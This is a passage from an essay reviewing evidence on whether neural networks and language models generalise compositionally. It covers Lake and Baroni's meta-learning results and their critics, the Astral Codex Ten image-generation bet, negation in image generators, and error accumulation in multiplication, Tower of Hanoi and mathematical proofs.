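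Willkomm and colleagues also tested the two parts of each phrase separately, asking first for the result of the inner part and then for the result of the outer operation with the inner part's correct answer filled in. The network got both right in 98.8% of cases for one pattern and 100% for the other. Its failure on whole phrases was like knowing that 3 + 4 = 7 and that 7 × 2 = 14 but being unable to work out (3 + 4) × 2. In about 80% of the swap-join-swap cases, it answered as if all three operations were swaps.

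Lake and Baroni's concession does not cover this failure, since the lengths and types of operation were all within the training range. The result suggests a remedy, because a system that wrote down the inner result and then used it in the outer step would have answered nearly all these phrases correctly. Woydt and colleagues had similarly argued that a network should check and revise its guesses about the rules instead of answering in one pass. But the 2023 claim was about a network that does not write down its steps, so the success of one that does would not vindicate the claim.

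### The defence that people err too

Lake and Baroni reported that participants sometimes gave one disc for each word, as if "wif" named a colour, or kept discs in the order of the words when they should have swapped them. To reproduce this, Lake and Baroni trained the main version of the network on correct answers 80% of the time and on answers with these two kinds of error 20% of the time. When they drew answers at random according to the network's probabilities, instead of taking its most probable answer, 82.4% were correct, close to the human 80.7%.

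That match is weak evidence, because Lake and Baroni had chosen the proportion of errors to fit the human score. The mix of errors also differed, with one-disc-per-word answers making up 56.3% of the network's errors but 24.4% of people's. They also compared the network with a symbolic model that already had the correct rules and made the same kinds of error, and the two predicted people's answers about equally well. The network had to learn the rules from examples, which is an achievement, but its fit to human errors on this task gives no reason to prefer the network to a symbol system.

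A second experiment favours the network more clearly. Lake and Baroni asked 29 other people to guess the meanings of seven invented phrases without any examples. A network trained on some participants' guesses predicted the others' guesses much better than the symbolic model did. However, it had learned people's preferences from data and applied them too rigidly in a follow-up. People usually assume that a new word has a new meaning, but they relax this assumption when they see counterexamples. People followed the assumption in 68.2% of their answers, compared with 98.0% for the network.

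Meta-learning has produced human-like behaviour in other work. In *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning*, a meta-trained network handled pairings of colours and animals that were missing from its study examples. Like people, it did better when trials of the same kind were grouped in blocks than when they were mixed.

The closest thing to a public reply to the critics is the 2025 review that Lake wrote with Griffiths and colleagues. They argue that because people follow rules imperfectly, networks trained to behave symbolically will probably describe human thinking more precisely than pure symbol systems do. They also call for testing people and machines under relatively equal conditions.

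Nobody yet knows whether the newly found failures are human-like, because nobody has given people the same phrases. Goodale and Mascarenhas strongly suspect that people would do better, and think those who made the claim should have to test this. They are probably right about people, since it is hard to imagine someone who can learn to repeat a disc three or five times but not four. Still, Lake and Baroni's experiment improved on earlier work by measuring what people do, and their critics have gone back to relying on intuition.

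### Whether good behaviour would be enough

Goodale and Mascarenhas also argue that even a perfect score would not have met the 1988 challenge, which was to explain why minds are systematic. They imagine a population of minds whose language has only four sentences: "a sees a", "a sees b", "b sees a" and "b sees b". Each mind could store the sentences as a list, and its behavior would be completely systematic. But the list would not explain why every mind has all four sentences and none has only three. Goodale and Mascarenhas object that Lake and Baroni likewise never explain how their training guarantees systematicity or why systematicity results from it.

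The objection is right about what the 1988 argument demanded, but it gives Lake and Baroni too little credit. A form of training that reliably produced systematic networks would partly explain why systematic minds are normal. Lake and Baroni propose that practice and incentives cause learners to become systematic. They point out that children are not born with an adult's ability to combine operations, and that this ability changes between infancy and preschool.

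The proposal remains incomplete. Lake and Baroni acknowledge that no child practises on a long series of invented grammars, and their participants managed the task without such training. Lake and Baroni also report that some training runs failed to reach a good solution. More seriously, even the successful runs produced networks with the gaps that later studies found.

### What is left of the claim

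The claim about learning new words has held up. After suitable practice, a standard transformer with no symbolic components can learn an invented word from one example and use it in combinations it has not seen, if the operations are of a familiar kind. Willkomm and colleagues reproduced this result. Lake and Baroni also obtained it on older tests, where their network, using a simple form of meta-learning, got 99.8% of SCAN's new-verb commands and over 99% of the lexical cases in COGS right. But it got every item wrong on SCAN's length test and on the three structural types in COGS.

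The method also works outside language. In *Compositional-ARC*, Mondorf, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on puzzles in which an object's shape, its colour and a neighbouring object each signal a change, such as a rotation or a move. The examples showed changes singly and in pairs, and the test required all three at once. The network scored 78.3%, while three general-purpose language models, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and o3-mini, scored between 0.5% and 2.7%. Those models are now old and had not been trained on such puzzles, so the gap mainly shows the value of that training. The network also relied on the examples of pairs. Across several versions of the test, it averaged 87% with them and only 21% without them.

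The network matched human systematicity on the ten phrases that both it and people answered, but this has not been tested on the rest of the language. The claim to have met the 1988 challenge fails because the network has arbitrary gaps of the kind Fodor and Pylyshyn described, and the training method does not yet explain why people lack them. This doesn't show that all neural networks must have such gaps, because the evidence comes from small networks that were trained on a narrow range of languages and answered in one pass. Willkomm and colleagues propose training on a wider range to find out whether the failure to combine operations disappears or only moves to longer combinations.

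## A bet on whether image generators would follow complex descriptions

In June 2022 an optimist and a sceptic made a bet about image generators, neural networks that produce a picture from a written description, or prompt. Unlike the two sides in the disputes described so far, they agreed beforehand on what would count as success, setting a test, a pass mark and a deadline.

### A horse riding an astronaut

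In the spring of 2022, OpenAI's DALL-E 2 and Google's Imagen impressed many people with pictures of an astronaut riding a horse. Marcus pointed out in *Horse rides astronaut* that Imagen failed in all four attempts to draw the reverse, a horse riding an astronaut, and so did another model.

Defenders suggested that the training data lacked such pictures, or that Imagen had enough common sense to reject the idea. Then Behnam Neyshabur, a scientist at Google, got Imagen to draw the scene by wording the prompt differently. Marcus inferred that Imagen could draw the picture but did not understand the sentence, and that it was closer to matching keywords than to working out meaning from grammar. The rewording does show that Imagen could draw the scene, but the earlier failures could also have a milder explanation, that the network tended to draw the usual arrangement unless the prompt was very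 explicit. Marcus had no access to Imagen and acknowledged that he was relying on other people's examples.

Larger studies supported him. *Testing Relational Understanding in Text-Guided Image Generation* (Conwell and Ullman, 2022) tested DALL-E 2 on 15 basic relations between objects or people, and 169 participants judged that only about 22% of the images matched the prompts. *DALL-E 2 Fails to Reliably Capture Common Syntactic Processes* (Leivada, Murphy and Marcus, 2022) found the model unreliable on eight features of grammar, including word order and negation.

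### The terms of the bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, had noticed similar failures in DALL-E 2 and expected them to disappear after "a few months of future research". A commenter called Vitor thought they came from the lack of an internal model of the world. Truly solving the problem, he wrote, seemed "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building human-level AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*, they bet $100 on five pictures:

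- a woman in a library, in stained glass, with a raven on her shoulder and a key in the raven's mouth
- a man in a factory, in oils, looking at a cat in a top hat
- a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- a farmer in a cathedral, in pixel art, holding a red basketball

On June 1, 2025, they would give these prompts to the best image generator they could access and generate ten images for each. Alexander would win if at least three of the prompts each produced an image that was right in every detail. The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

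These terms require accurate detail but little reliability. A system that gets a prompt right only one time in five has an 89% chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts (1 − 0.8^10).

Alexander's confidence came from how language models had improved, as he explained in Astral Codex Ten's *My Bet*. In 2020 Marcus had published a list of simple prompts that GPT-2 failed. Alexander tried nine of them on a later version of GPT-3, which got between five and seven right, depending on how strictly he marked. He also tried similar new prompts, to check that OpenAI had not just added the published ones by hand. He expected image generators to improve in the same way, and guessed that within a year or two OpenAI would release a DALL-E 3 that was much bigger "but otherwise basically no different" and solved all these problems.

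### How the scores rose

| Date | System | Prompts fully right |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 of 5 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 1 of 5 |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 of 5 |
| June 1, 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 of 5 |

Alexander originally gave the September 2022 images a higher score. In *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, on Astral Codex Ten, he declared victory because he thought Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not draw people, so he had replaced them with robots. Readers objected, and evaluators at the data-labelling company Surge AI accepted only the cat. No llama clearly had a bell on its tail, and the robot with the basketball did not look much like a farmer. Alexander agreed to wait until 2025.

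Surge's Edwin Chen ran the test again in January 2024 and reported the results in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet* (Chen, 2024). DALL-E 3 got the cat prompt right in nine of ten images and the farmer prompt in two of ten, but failed the other three prompts every time. Midjourney, a rival system, failed on all 50 images. Two of DALL-E 3's fox pictures came close, so Chen asked people to describe them without seeing the prompt, which kept it from influencing what they saw. One person described a fox floating next to the astronaut, and another took the lipstick for a cherry.

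Google's Imagen 3 probably reached the pass mark in late 2024. *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, an informal test, counted 4 of 5 scenes as correct, while Alexander counted 3 in images from the same model. No agreed judge scored those images. On June 1, 2025, GPT-4o produced all five scenes correctly on the first try, much better than the bet required. Gwern accepted the result and was willing to count the ball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

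Alexander won the bet, but his other forecasts were less accurate. The failures lasted for years, not a few months, and DALL-E 3 did not solve them. The result also doesn't show that size caused the improvement. DALL-E 2 gradually turns random noise into a picture, while *LogicVal* (Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama, 2026) describes OpenAI's later GPT Image models as autoregressive, meaning they generate an image piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. OpenAI has not published a comparison separating the effects of design, data and size. Vitor lost on terms he had accepted, although five prompts could never show that the problem was "truly" solved.

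### Were the prompts in the training data?

In *Scott Alexander’s Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won the bet but rejected the suggestion that AI had therefore mastered compositionality in images. He asked GPT-4o to draw five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle with no wheels. It failed four times in a row. In one picture, the person had two arms, the bear had two heads and the bicycle had one wheel.

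Marcus also suspected contamination. The five prompts had been public for three years, so developers could have trained on them or on images made to match them. As in his training-space argument, a combination that seems new may not be new to the network.

Nobody can rule this out for the five prompts without seeing OpenAI's training data. Publishing the prompts was evidently not enough for a model to pass them, since DALL-E 3 still failed three after 18 months. Marcus's comparison of old and new prompts is also weaker than it looks, because his new ones were harder. None of the prompts in the bet required a body with missing or extra parts.

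Image generators also succeeded on many other prompts, where contamination cannot explain the results. Marcus himself found that GPT-4o could draw a nightclub scene in which a scientist held a blue frisbee with a red basketball on top of it. *An Empirical Study of GPT-4o Image Generation Capabilities* (2025) had already reported that the model was excellent at giving objects the right properties, numbers and relations. In April 2026, Willison shared a picture by OpenAI's ChatGPT Images 2.0 of a horse riding an astronaut, who was riding a pelican, which was riding a bicycle.

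Older benchmarks have the same weakness as the bet. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) reports that scores on GenEval, a widely used test of objects, colours, counts and positions, rose from 0.61 in 2023 to about 0.90. *UniEvo-VL* (2026) added a newer version of the test, partly because developers may have trained their models to do well on the original or used its contents as training data. Prompts written in 2026 are a better test of current systems.

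### Relations and counts on fresh prompts

Abraham and colleagues wrote prompts for scenes of three to nine simple objects, such as red cubes and metal spheres. Each prompt gave the number of objects and at least one condition, such as that every cube must have a sphere behind it. Two of the researchers checked the images by eye. The table shows how often an image matched its whole prompt for Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and for GPT-Image-2, the model behind ChatGPT Images 2.0.

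| Conditions in the prompt | Gemini-3-Pro-Image | GPT-Image-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 85% | 58% |
| 3 | 48% | 20% |
| 6 | 20% | 0% |

When a prompt set a single condition on the properties of objects, Gemini succeeded at least 91% of the time. On conditions like the one about cubes and spheres, Gemini succeeded 67% of the time and GPT-Image-2 20%. Many of GPT-Image-2's failures were counting errors, and its overall score on single conditions rises to 83% if the number of objects is ignored. Abraham and colleagues used cheaper settings and generated one image per prompt, so better settings or the ten attempts allowed in the bet might have produced higher scores.

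### Is the limit like human working memory?

Alexander had found his own hard case, a prompt that GPT-4o could not get quite right. It asked for a fox wearing lipstick, with a basketball under its arm, a newspaper with a particular headline, and a raven on its shoulder holding a key. He compared the model to a person trying to keep a long description in working memory after hearing it once, though he admitted that the model has access to the prompt the whole time. He expected the problem to go away once models could draw part of a picture, check the prompt and then continue.

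The drop in the table fits his comparison, but some drop would occur anyway. If Gemini had an independent 85% chance of meeting each condition, it would meet all three 61% of the time and all six 38% of the time. It managed 48% and 20%. The extra loss could come from a limit on how many conditions the model can handle together, or from longer prompts including harder conditions. Abraham and colleagues took each condition in a prompt from a different class, and any six of their nine classes include at least one that requires relations among several objects.

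The evidence is better for his idea that planning would help. Hu and colleagues tested models on 801 difficult prompts and counted a picture as correct only if it met every requirement. The best image generator, Nano Banana Pro (Gemini-3-Pro-Image), scored 23.9%. GPT-6 Astra, a language model that drew by writing a program and could search the web, scored 40.5%. Having another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, rewrite the prompts raised the score of OpenAI's newer GPT-Image-2.5 from 14.9% to 33.0%.

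The rewriting helped most when the prompt left something to work out. On prompts that required a calculation, the score rose from 6.5% to 55.8%, but on spatial prompts it fell from 18.4% to 12.5%. A language model can work out what a picture should contain, but the image generator still has to put everything in the right place. OpenAI has also built planning into ChatGPT Images 2.0, which reasons before it draws, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* (2026).

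### Negation

Negation remains difficult for models that anyone can download. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) tested eleven of them in *NegT2IBench* on matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". Nine did worse on the negated prompts, and average accuracy on colour fell from 85.0% to 31.3%.

Leading commercial systems have largely solved the simplest cases. In *When Chekhov's Gun Fires Anyway*, Huang, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that three such systems drew a forbidden object in at most 12% of images. But all eight systems they tested, commercial or not, often drew things that a prompt mentioned only in a comparison, as part of someone's beliefs or as hidden from view. When a prompt described a coach "as fierce as a tiger", Gemini put a tiger on the team's emblem. The error rate was at least 32% for each of these three kinds of prompt. It would probably be lower on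 ordinary prompts, because the study kept only prompts on which Gemini had already made the mistake.

Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) scored two of the same commercial systems at only about 0.09 in *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*. A score of 1 would mean that a model always draws a thing when asked and never when told not to. Their prompts included subtler negations, such as "an unlit lamp", and their automatic measure often gave no clear result on whether the thing was there. Huang and colleagues checked their automatic judge against human labels and found substantial agreement, so Huang's result is a better guide to simple negation.

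### Marcus's prediction for the end of 2027

Marcus had found half a dozen clear failures in GPT-4o in less than an hour. He ended his reply by predicting that people would still find such counterexamples easily at the end of 2027 because of "limitations inherent in LLMs". Alexander might agree about the counterexamples. In 2022 Marcus had offered to bet that he could find many failures in GPT-4 within a day, and Alexander declined in Astral Codex Ten's *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* because he also expected Marcus to find them.

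With about a year to go, the prediction is on course. The best evidence comes from Abraham and colleagues, who did not select prompts that models had failed. At the rates they measured, anyone who tried a dozen prompts with three conditions each would probably find about six failures by Gemini and more by GPT-Image-2. Hu and colleagues' low scores are weaker evidence, because they kept only prompts that current models did poorly on. Everyday examples are also easy to find. In *ChatGPT Images 2.0 Still Can’t Draw the Seven-legged Spider I Want*, Keleher asked for a spider without its left front leg and got one missing a different leg.

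However, some of the old counterexamples have stopped working. *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications* (2025) found that ChatGPT could now draw a violin without a bridge, which it had failed to do three times in November 2024. Hu and colleagues rejected one prompt as too easy for GPT-Image-2, although the prompt specified eight relations among household objects. They counted the resulting picture as correct, which was generous because the prompt names ten objects but asks for exactly eight.

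Marcus's explanation for the failures is harder to support than his prediction that they will continue. If a limitation is inherent in this kind of system, the best models should share it, and on some tasks they don't. When a prompt required one count to equal or exceed another, GPT-Image-2 succeeded 40% of the time and Gemini succeeded every time, though on a small number of prompts. Also, no one has measured how often people make mistakes when drawing scenes with six conditions.

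## Long multiplication, puzzles and proofs

Image generators make more mistakes as a prompt adds conditions. Critics have similarly claimed that language models can do single steps but fail as the number of steps grows. *Faith and Fate* (Dziri, Lu and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known version of this claim, arguing that transformers may have an inherent weakness here because they write their answers one token at a time. Later tests have ranged from an 11-move puzzle to one with more than a million moves. Meanwhile, AI systems have proved conjectures that had been open for decades.

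### Three tasks of adjustable size

Dziri and colleagues chose tasks that they could make larger without changing the rules. One was multiplying numbers of up to five digits. Another was a logic puzzle in which clues determine who lives in each house and which pet they have. In the third, the model received a list of whole numbers between −5 and 5 and had to pick the numbers with the highest total without picking two that were next to each other in the list. From the list 3, 5, 4, for example, the best choice is 3 and 4, even though 5 is the largest number.

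They drew each calculation as a graph that links every intermediate result to the results it depends on. In 7 × 49, the product 7 × 9 = 63 gives the last digit, 3, and a carry of 6. Adding the carry to 7 × 4 = 28 makes 34, so the answer is 343. Larger problems have graphs that are wider, with more results to track, and deeper, with longer chains of dependent steps.

GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. *Beyond Accuracy* (Patil, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports that it scored 4% on four-digit numbers. On all three tasks, accuracy fell to nearly zero as the problems grew.

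To test whether lack of practice explained this, Dziri and colleagues trained GPT-3 further on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It then solved nearly all new problems of the sizes it had practised but failed on larger ones. Training on written-out steps gave the same pattern. Because networks sometimes begin to generalize late, the researchers also kept training long after the scores had levelled off. This cost $90,000 and did not improve its performance on larger problems. Small networks had failed in much the same way on SCAN and COGS.

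### Fragments of familiar calculations

Dziri and colleagues suspected that the models were matching fragments of calculations from their training data, not applying a general procedure. To test this, they counted how often the partial calculations in each new problem occurred in the training data. Fragments from problems that a model got right were more common there than fragments from problems it got wrong. This is only a correlation, and common fragments may also be easier.

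Two other findings strengthen the case. When models got a product wrong, they often still got right the digits that can be found without the whole calculation. For example, 47 × 36 must end in 2 because 7 × 6 = 42, and its first digit depends mostly on the first digits of the two numbers. Also, 82.3% of the trained GPT-3's correct answers to four-digit by two-digit problems, a size it had not practised, followed written steps that contained at least one error. Those answers can't have come from carrying out the steps as written.

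The evidence for fragment matching is therefore fairly good for GPT-3, a model from 2020. But Dziri and colleagues had no access to its internal activity, and they acknowledged that they couldn't afford to test larger models or much more training.

### How errors accumulate

They also gave a mathematical reason to expect failure. Suppose that a model makes an error in a fixed share of its steps, that the errors are independent, and that a single error ruins the answer. The chance of getting all n steps right is

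(1 − error rate)^n

If each step has an independent 1% chance of error, the probability of getting all 100 steps right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. With a 0.01% error rate, the probability is 0.9999^100, or about 99%, and it doesn't fall to 37% until the chain has 10,000 steps. Reducing the error rate a hundredfold lets a model complete chains about a hundred times as long with the same reliability.

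The calculation assumes that nobody checks the steps. Dziri and colleagues did consider a model that recovers from a mistake by luck. Let ε be the chance of an error at each step and c the chance that a calculation that has gone wrong returns to the right track at the next step. If s is the chance of being right after one step, the chance after the next is

(1 − ε) × s + c × (1 − s)

Over many steps, the success rate approaches c / (c + ε). Dziri and colleagues assumed that c is tiny, since a wrong intermediate result rarely leads to the right answer. With an error rate ε of 1% and a recovery rate c of 0.01%, the long-run success rate is about 1%. But if the model reviewed its work and repaired half of its outstanding mistakes at each step, the same formula would give about 98%. The pessimistic conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that models don't repair their errors.

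The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) tested models on long tasks after giving them the plan and all the knowledge they needed. Models were more likely to make mistakes when their context already contained their own earlier mistakes. Larger models had the same problem, but letting models reason at length reduced it.

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, found that the independent-error formula fits real scores poorly. They propose that small inaccuracies in attention build up over a long text until they tip the model into choosing a wrong token. In one simple case, their formula for accuracy is

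1 − e^(−1 / (r × length²))

where r measures how noisy the model is. If r is 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at length 100 and 22% at length 200. With independent errors, a model that scored 98% at length 50 would still score 93% at length 200. Success on short tasks can therefore be a poor guide to success on long ones, even though nothing in the model has suddenly broken. Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on three reasoning models and eight tasks, including Dziri and colleagues' number-picking problem. It fitted most of them well but failed completely on one.

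### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tested whether reasoning models had overcome the problem. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, they used four puzzles and checked every move with a simulator. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is also there. The other two puzzles involved swapping rows of checkers and rearranging stacks of blocks.

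Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a reasoning model from Anthropic, solved Tower of Hanoi almost every time with five disks, which take 31 moves. With eight or more disks, which take at least 255 moves, its accuracy was close to zero. In River Crossing it failed with only three pairs, which take 11 moves. The other reasoning models also fell to near zero on every puzzle beyond some size. As puzzles approached that size, the models began to write less reasoning, although they were well below their output limits. Giving them the correct procedure for Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might be meeting "fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning".

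A sudden drop is weaker evidence of such a barrier than it appears, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. The table shows the chance of a flawless solution if errors are independent and equally likely at every move.

| Disks | Moves | 1% error per move | 0.1% error per move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 73% | 97% |
| 6 | 63 | 53% | 94% |
| 7 | 127 | 28% | 88% |
| 8 | 255 | 8% | 77% |
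| 10 | 1,023 | 0.003% | 36% |

Even a constant error rate makes accuracy fall sharply when a few disks are added. Shojaee and colleagues observed a still steeper fall, as one would expect if errors build up in the way Raju and Netrapalli describe. Claude's first mistake also came earlier in some longer puzzles, before move 50 with 12 disks but around move 100 with ten, which an independent, constant error rate would not explain.

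The River Crossing results are harder to explain this way, since a model that can make 31 correct moves in one puzzle should be able to make 11 in another. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that larger versions of River Crossing are rare on the web, so their solutions seldom appeared in the training data. If so, the River Crossing results are better evidence than the Tower of Hanoi results that models rely on familiar material.

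### Output limits and unsolvable puzzles

Lawsen (2025) published the best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, within days. In this comment, written largely by the language model Claude Opus, he argued that the failures came mainly from the design of the test. His strongest point was that some of the River Crossing puzzles had no solution. Shojaee and colleagues used a three-person boat for all the larger groups, but six or more pairs cannot cross with a boat that size. They counted every attempt at these puzzles as a failure.

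The error does not affect the smaller puzzles. According to *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), a puzzle with N pairs and a boat for k people has a solution if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the puzzle with three pairs and a boat for two, which meets that condition.

Lawsen also argued that models ran out of space, or stopped early to avoid running out. One model cut its list of moves short and wrote that this was to keep the answer from getting too long. But at about ten tokens per move, the Tower of Hanoi solution for eight disks takes some 2,550 tokens, and the models could write 64,000. Lawsen conceded that most models failed well before they reached the limit. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) reports that models given 30,000 tokens for the puzzle never had an answer cut off. The token limit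 can explain failures at 13 disks or more, and cutting answers short may explain some failures with fewer disks, but neither explains the wrong moves that models made early in their solutions.

In another test, Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints the solution to the Tower of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, though he ran only a few trials. The result shows that the models could write the procedure as code, but not that they could carry out all 32,767 moves themselves. Programs for this puzzle are also common on the web.

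### A million moves without an error

Newer models still fail on large puzzles in a single attempt. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (Utsho, Ameen and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and four other models on nine puzzles, including Tower of Hanoi and River Crossing. Accuracy was high on small puzzles but often fell by more than 50% beyond a certain size.

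They interpret abrupt drops as a sign that models rely on brittle shortcuts, since a model that reasoned should get worse gradually. But they also give the independent-error formula for Tower of Hanoi and note that it leads to a sharp collapse. That formula does not depend on whether a model reasons or takes shortcuts. They define the point of collapse as the size at which accuracy falls fastest, but this cannot distinguish reasoning from shortcuts either, because every falling curve has such a point.

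Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) achieved the strongest result on any of the four original puzzles by using a model in a different way. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they solved Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They used GPT-4.1-mini, a small model that does not reason at length, and gave it no tools. A program requested one move at a time from the model. Each request contained the general strategy, the current position and the previous move, and the model had to return the next move and the resulting position.

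For each move, the program collected answers until one was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is right with probability p and all the wrong votes go to the same alternative, the chance that a lead of k votes picks the right one is

1 / (1 + ((1 − p) / p)^k)

With p = 99.9% and k = 3, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, so a million-move solution would be flawless about 99.9% of the time. With a single answer per move, the chance of a flawless solution would be practically zero.

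Voting works only if different attempts make different mistakes. Meyerson and colleagues checked this by running the model twice on 10,000 random moves, and no move was wrong both times. In the full run, they also discarded answers that were very long or in the wrong format, because those were more likely to be wrong. One move still needed 18 rounds of voting.

The error rate per move hardly changed as the number of disks grew, so the difficulty with large puzzles comes from making many moves in one long answer, not from having many disks. Shojaee and colleagues had also tried supplying the procedure in *The Illusion of Thinking*, but here a program kept track of the position and split up the task, so the two studies are only partly comparable. Meyerson and colleagues' result shows that a language model can reliably follow the procedure at this length with such help. It leaves open how far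 a model can get in one unaided attempt, and they did not try the other puzzles.

### Multiplication by 2026

Multiplication scores depend on how much a model is allowed to write before it answers. Bolton, Tilaye and Day (2026), in *Close enough?*, asked five small models for immediate answers of at most ten tokens. The Qwen model with 2 billion parameters multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 26.5% of the time, and a small Gemma model did so 2.6% of the time. A model that must answer at once can't write out partial results, and the same restriction makes it hard for models to combine two remembered facts.

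The Qwen model's wrong answers were off by only 1.1% on average. Its wrong tens digits still had the right parity (odd or even) 92.7% of the time, compared with about 44% by chance. The model was evidently calculating part of the answer, not just guessing or recalling it. The Gemma and Llama models did not show this pattern.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) tested larger models. It measured a problem's difficulty by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of nonzero digits, so two four-digit numbers without zeros have a difficulty of 8 × 8 = 64. On a curve fitted to its scores, GPT-5.4's accuracy is above 99% for three-digit numbers without zeros, 68% for four-digit numbers and below 1% for five-digit numbers. GPT-5.4 does much better than GPT-4 did in 2023, but its accuracy falls just as suddenly, one or two digits later.

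Gemini 3.1 Pro made no mistakes in the original test, which went up to multiplying two five-digit numbers. Balter and colleagues then extended the test, and the model began to make mistakes only at a difficulty of about 360, as in 1,632,178,320 × 5,683,473,970. It also wrote at least ten times as much as the other models and took over an hour, while they took minutes. Its long written work is the most likely reason for its lead, but the models differ in other ways too, and nobody has varied only the amount of writing.

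| How the model answered | Model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Small Qwen model (2026) | 26.5% with three digits |
| No worked examples | GPT-4 (2023) | 59% with three digits, 4% with four |
| Settings of the 2026 test | GPT-5.4 | 68% with four digits, below 1% with five (fitted) |
| Very long output | Gemini 3.1 Pro | No errors until about ten digits |

The results Patil and colleagues reported in April 2026 are less different from these than they first seem. Their models solved problems step by step, and the ones they described as frontier models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, stayed above 50% up to eight digits. But both were small models from 2024, and any answer within 0.5% of the right one counted as correct, so a model could pass on two eight-digit numbers with only the first few digits right. All seven models failed at 15 digits. Patil and colleagues concluded that the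 225 pairs of digits in a 15-digit problem are far beyond any model's capacity. That goes too far, since they did not test the strongest reasoning models, and Gemini 3.1 Pro has handled problems with nearly 100 pairs.

When a model can use a calculator or a code interpreter, the length of the numbers hardly matters, because the model only has to recognize that it needs the tool and copy the numbers correctly. Bolton and colleagues note that commercial models often use tools for larger calculations, so a user may never see the weakness that these tests measure.

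Dziri and colleagues' results therefore hold only for the systems they tested. They also made the stronger claim that writing an answer in sequence is "a fundamental challenge" that telling a model to work step by step cannot resolve. Gemini 3.1 Pro also writes in sequence, yet it multiplies numbers twice as long as any in their study. As they said, telling GPT-4 to write out steps was not enough, but later models have learned through further training to use such steps much better.

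### Proofs, search and checking

A mathematical proof also has many steps, and one false step can ruin it. On October 26, 2026, OpenAI published a proof by its models of the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. The models found the proof on October 18, and by the next day there was a version in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every inference. Bolton and colleagues mention other examples from 2026, including solutions to some of Paul Erdős's problems and a proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, but they point out that language models are still notoriously unreliable at arithmetic.

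These problems were open, so the training data contained no finished proof to copy. The models probably reused familiar fragments, as mathematicians do, but they had to combine them into a long, new argument. This is strong evidence against the view that transformer-based systems can't do long compositions beyond those they have seen. Such systems also rely on reinforcement learning, written steps and a lot of computation for each problem, so the proofs are not evidence that scale alone was enough. Dziri and colleagues themselves recommended combining transformers with planning and with methods that improve a first attempt.

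A system whose attempts often fail can still complete a long chain of steps if it can recognize failures and keep what has worked. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, illustrate this with a hypothetical task of 100 steps. A checker rejects half of the attempts at each step, and the system tries a rejected step again, up to 12 times, without redoing the earlier ones. If at most one in 5,000 accepted steps is wrong, the whole chain succeeds more than 95.6% of the time and takes fewer than 200 attempts on average. Without retries, a system with a 50% chance of getting each step right would almost never complete the chain.

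Searching through complete answers can also help. Liu and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model multiplication problems with six-digit numbers in base 7. It solved 14% of them at the first attempt and 84% within 32 attempts. If it had had a 14% chance of solving each problem on every attempt, it would have solved about 99% within 32. The failures were evidently concentrated in particular problems, which more attempts of the same kind may never solve. Someone also has to pick out the right answer, which the researchers in this experiment already knew.

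Lean is an unusually good checker because it accepts practically no false inferences, so a long proof is hardly more likely than a short one to contain an undetected error. Mathematicians still have to confirm that the formal statement means what they intended. Lean also can't supply a missing idea, so a search may end without a proof. For local smoothing, the dates suggest that Lean confirmed a finished argument and did not guide the search step by step. If so, the models must have avoided or corrected their mistakes largely by other means.

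Most tasks have no checker as strict as Lean. With a weaker checker, more attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but not that a passing answer is correct. If 1% of accepted steps are wrong and nobody catches the errors later, a chain of 100 steps is again right only about 37% of the time, however many attempts the system makes per step.

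## Reversed facts and facts joined in two steps

Language models have also failed at inferences of one or two steps from facts they could state, even though these give fewer chances for error than a long calculation. Some models could name a celebrity's mother but could not name the son when given the mother. Others could state that *Hamlet* is set in Denmark and that Denmark's capital is Copenhagen, but could not name the capital of the country where *Hamlet* is set.

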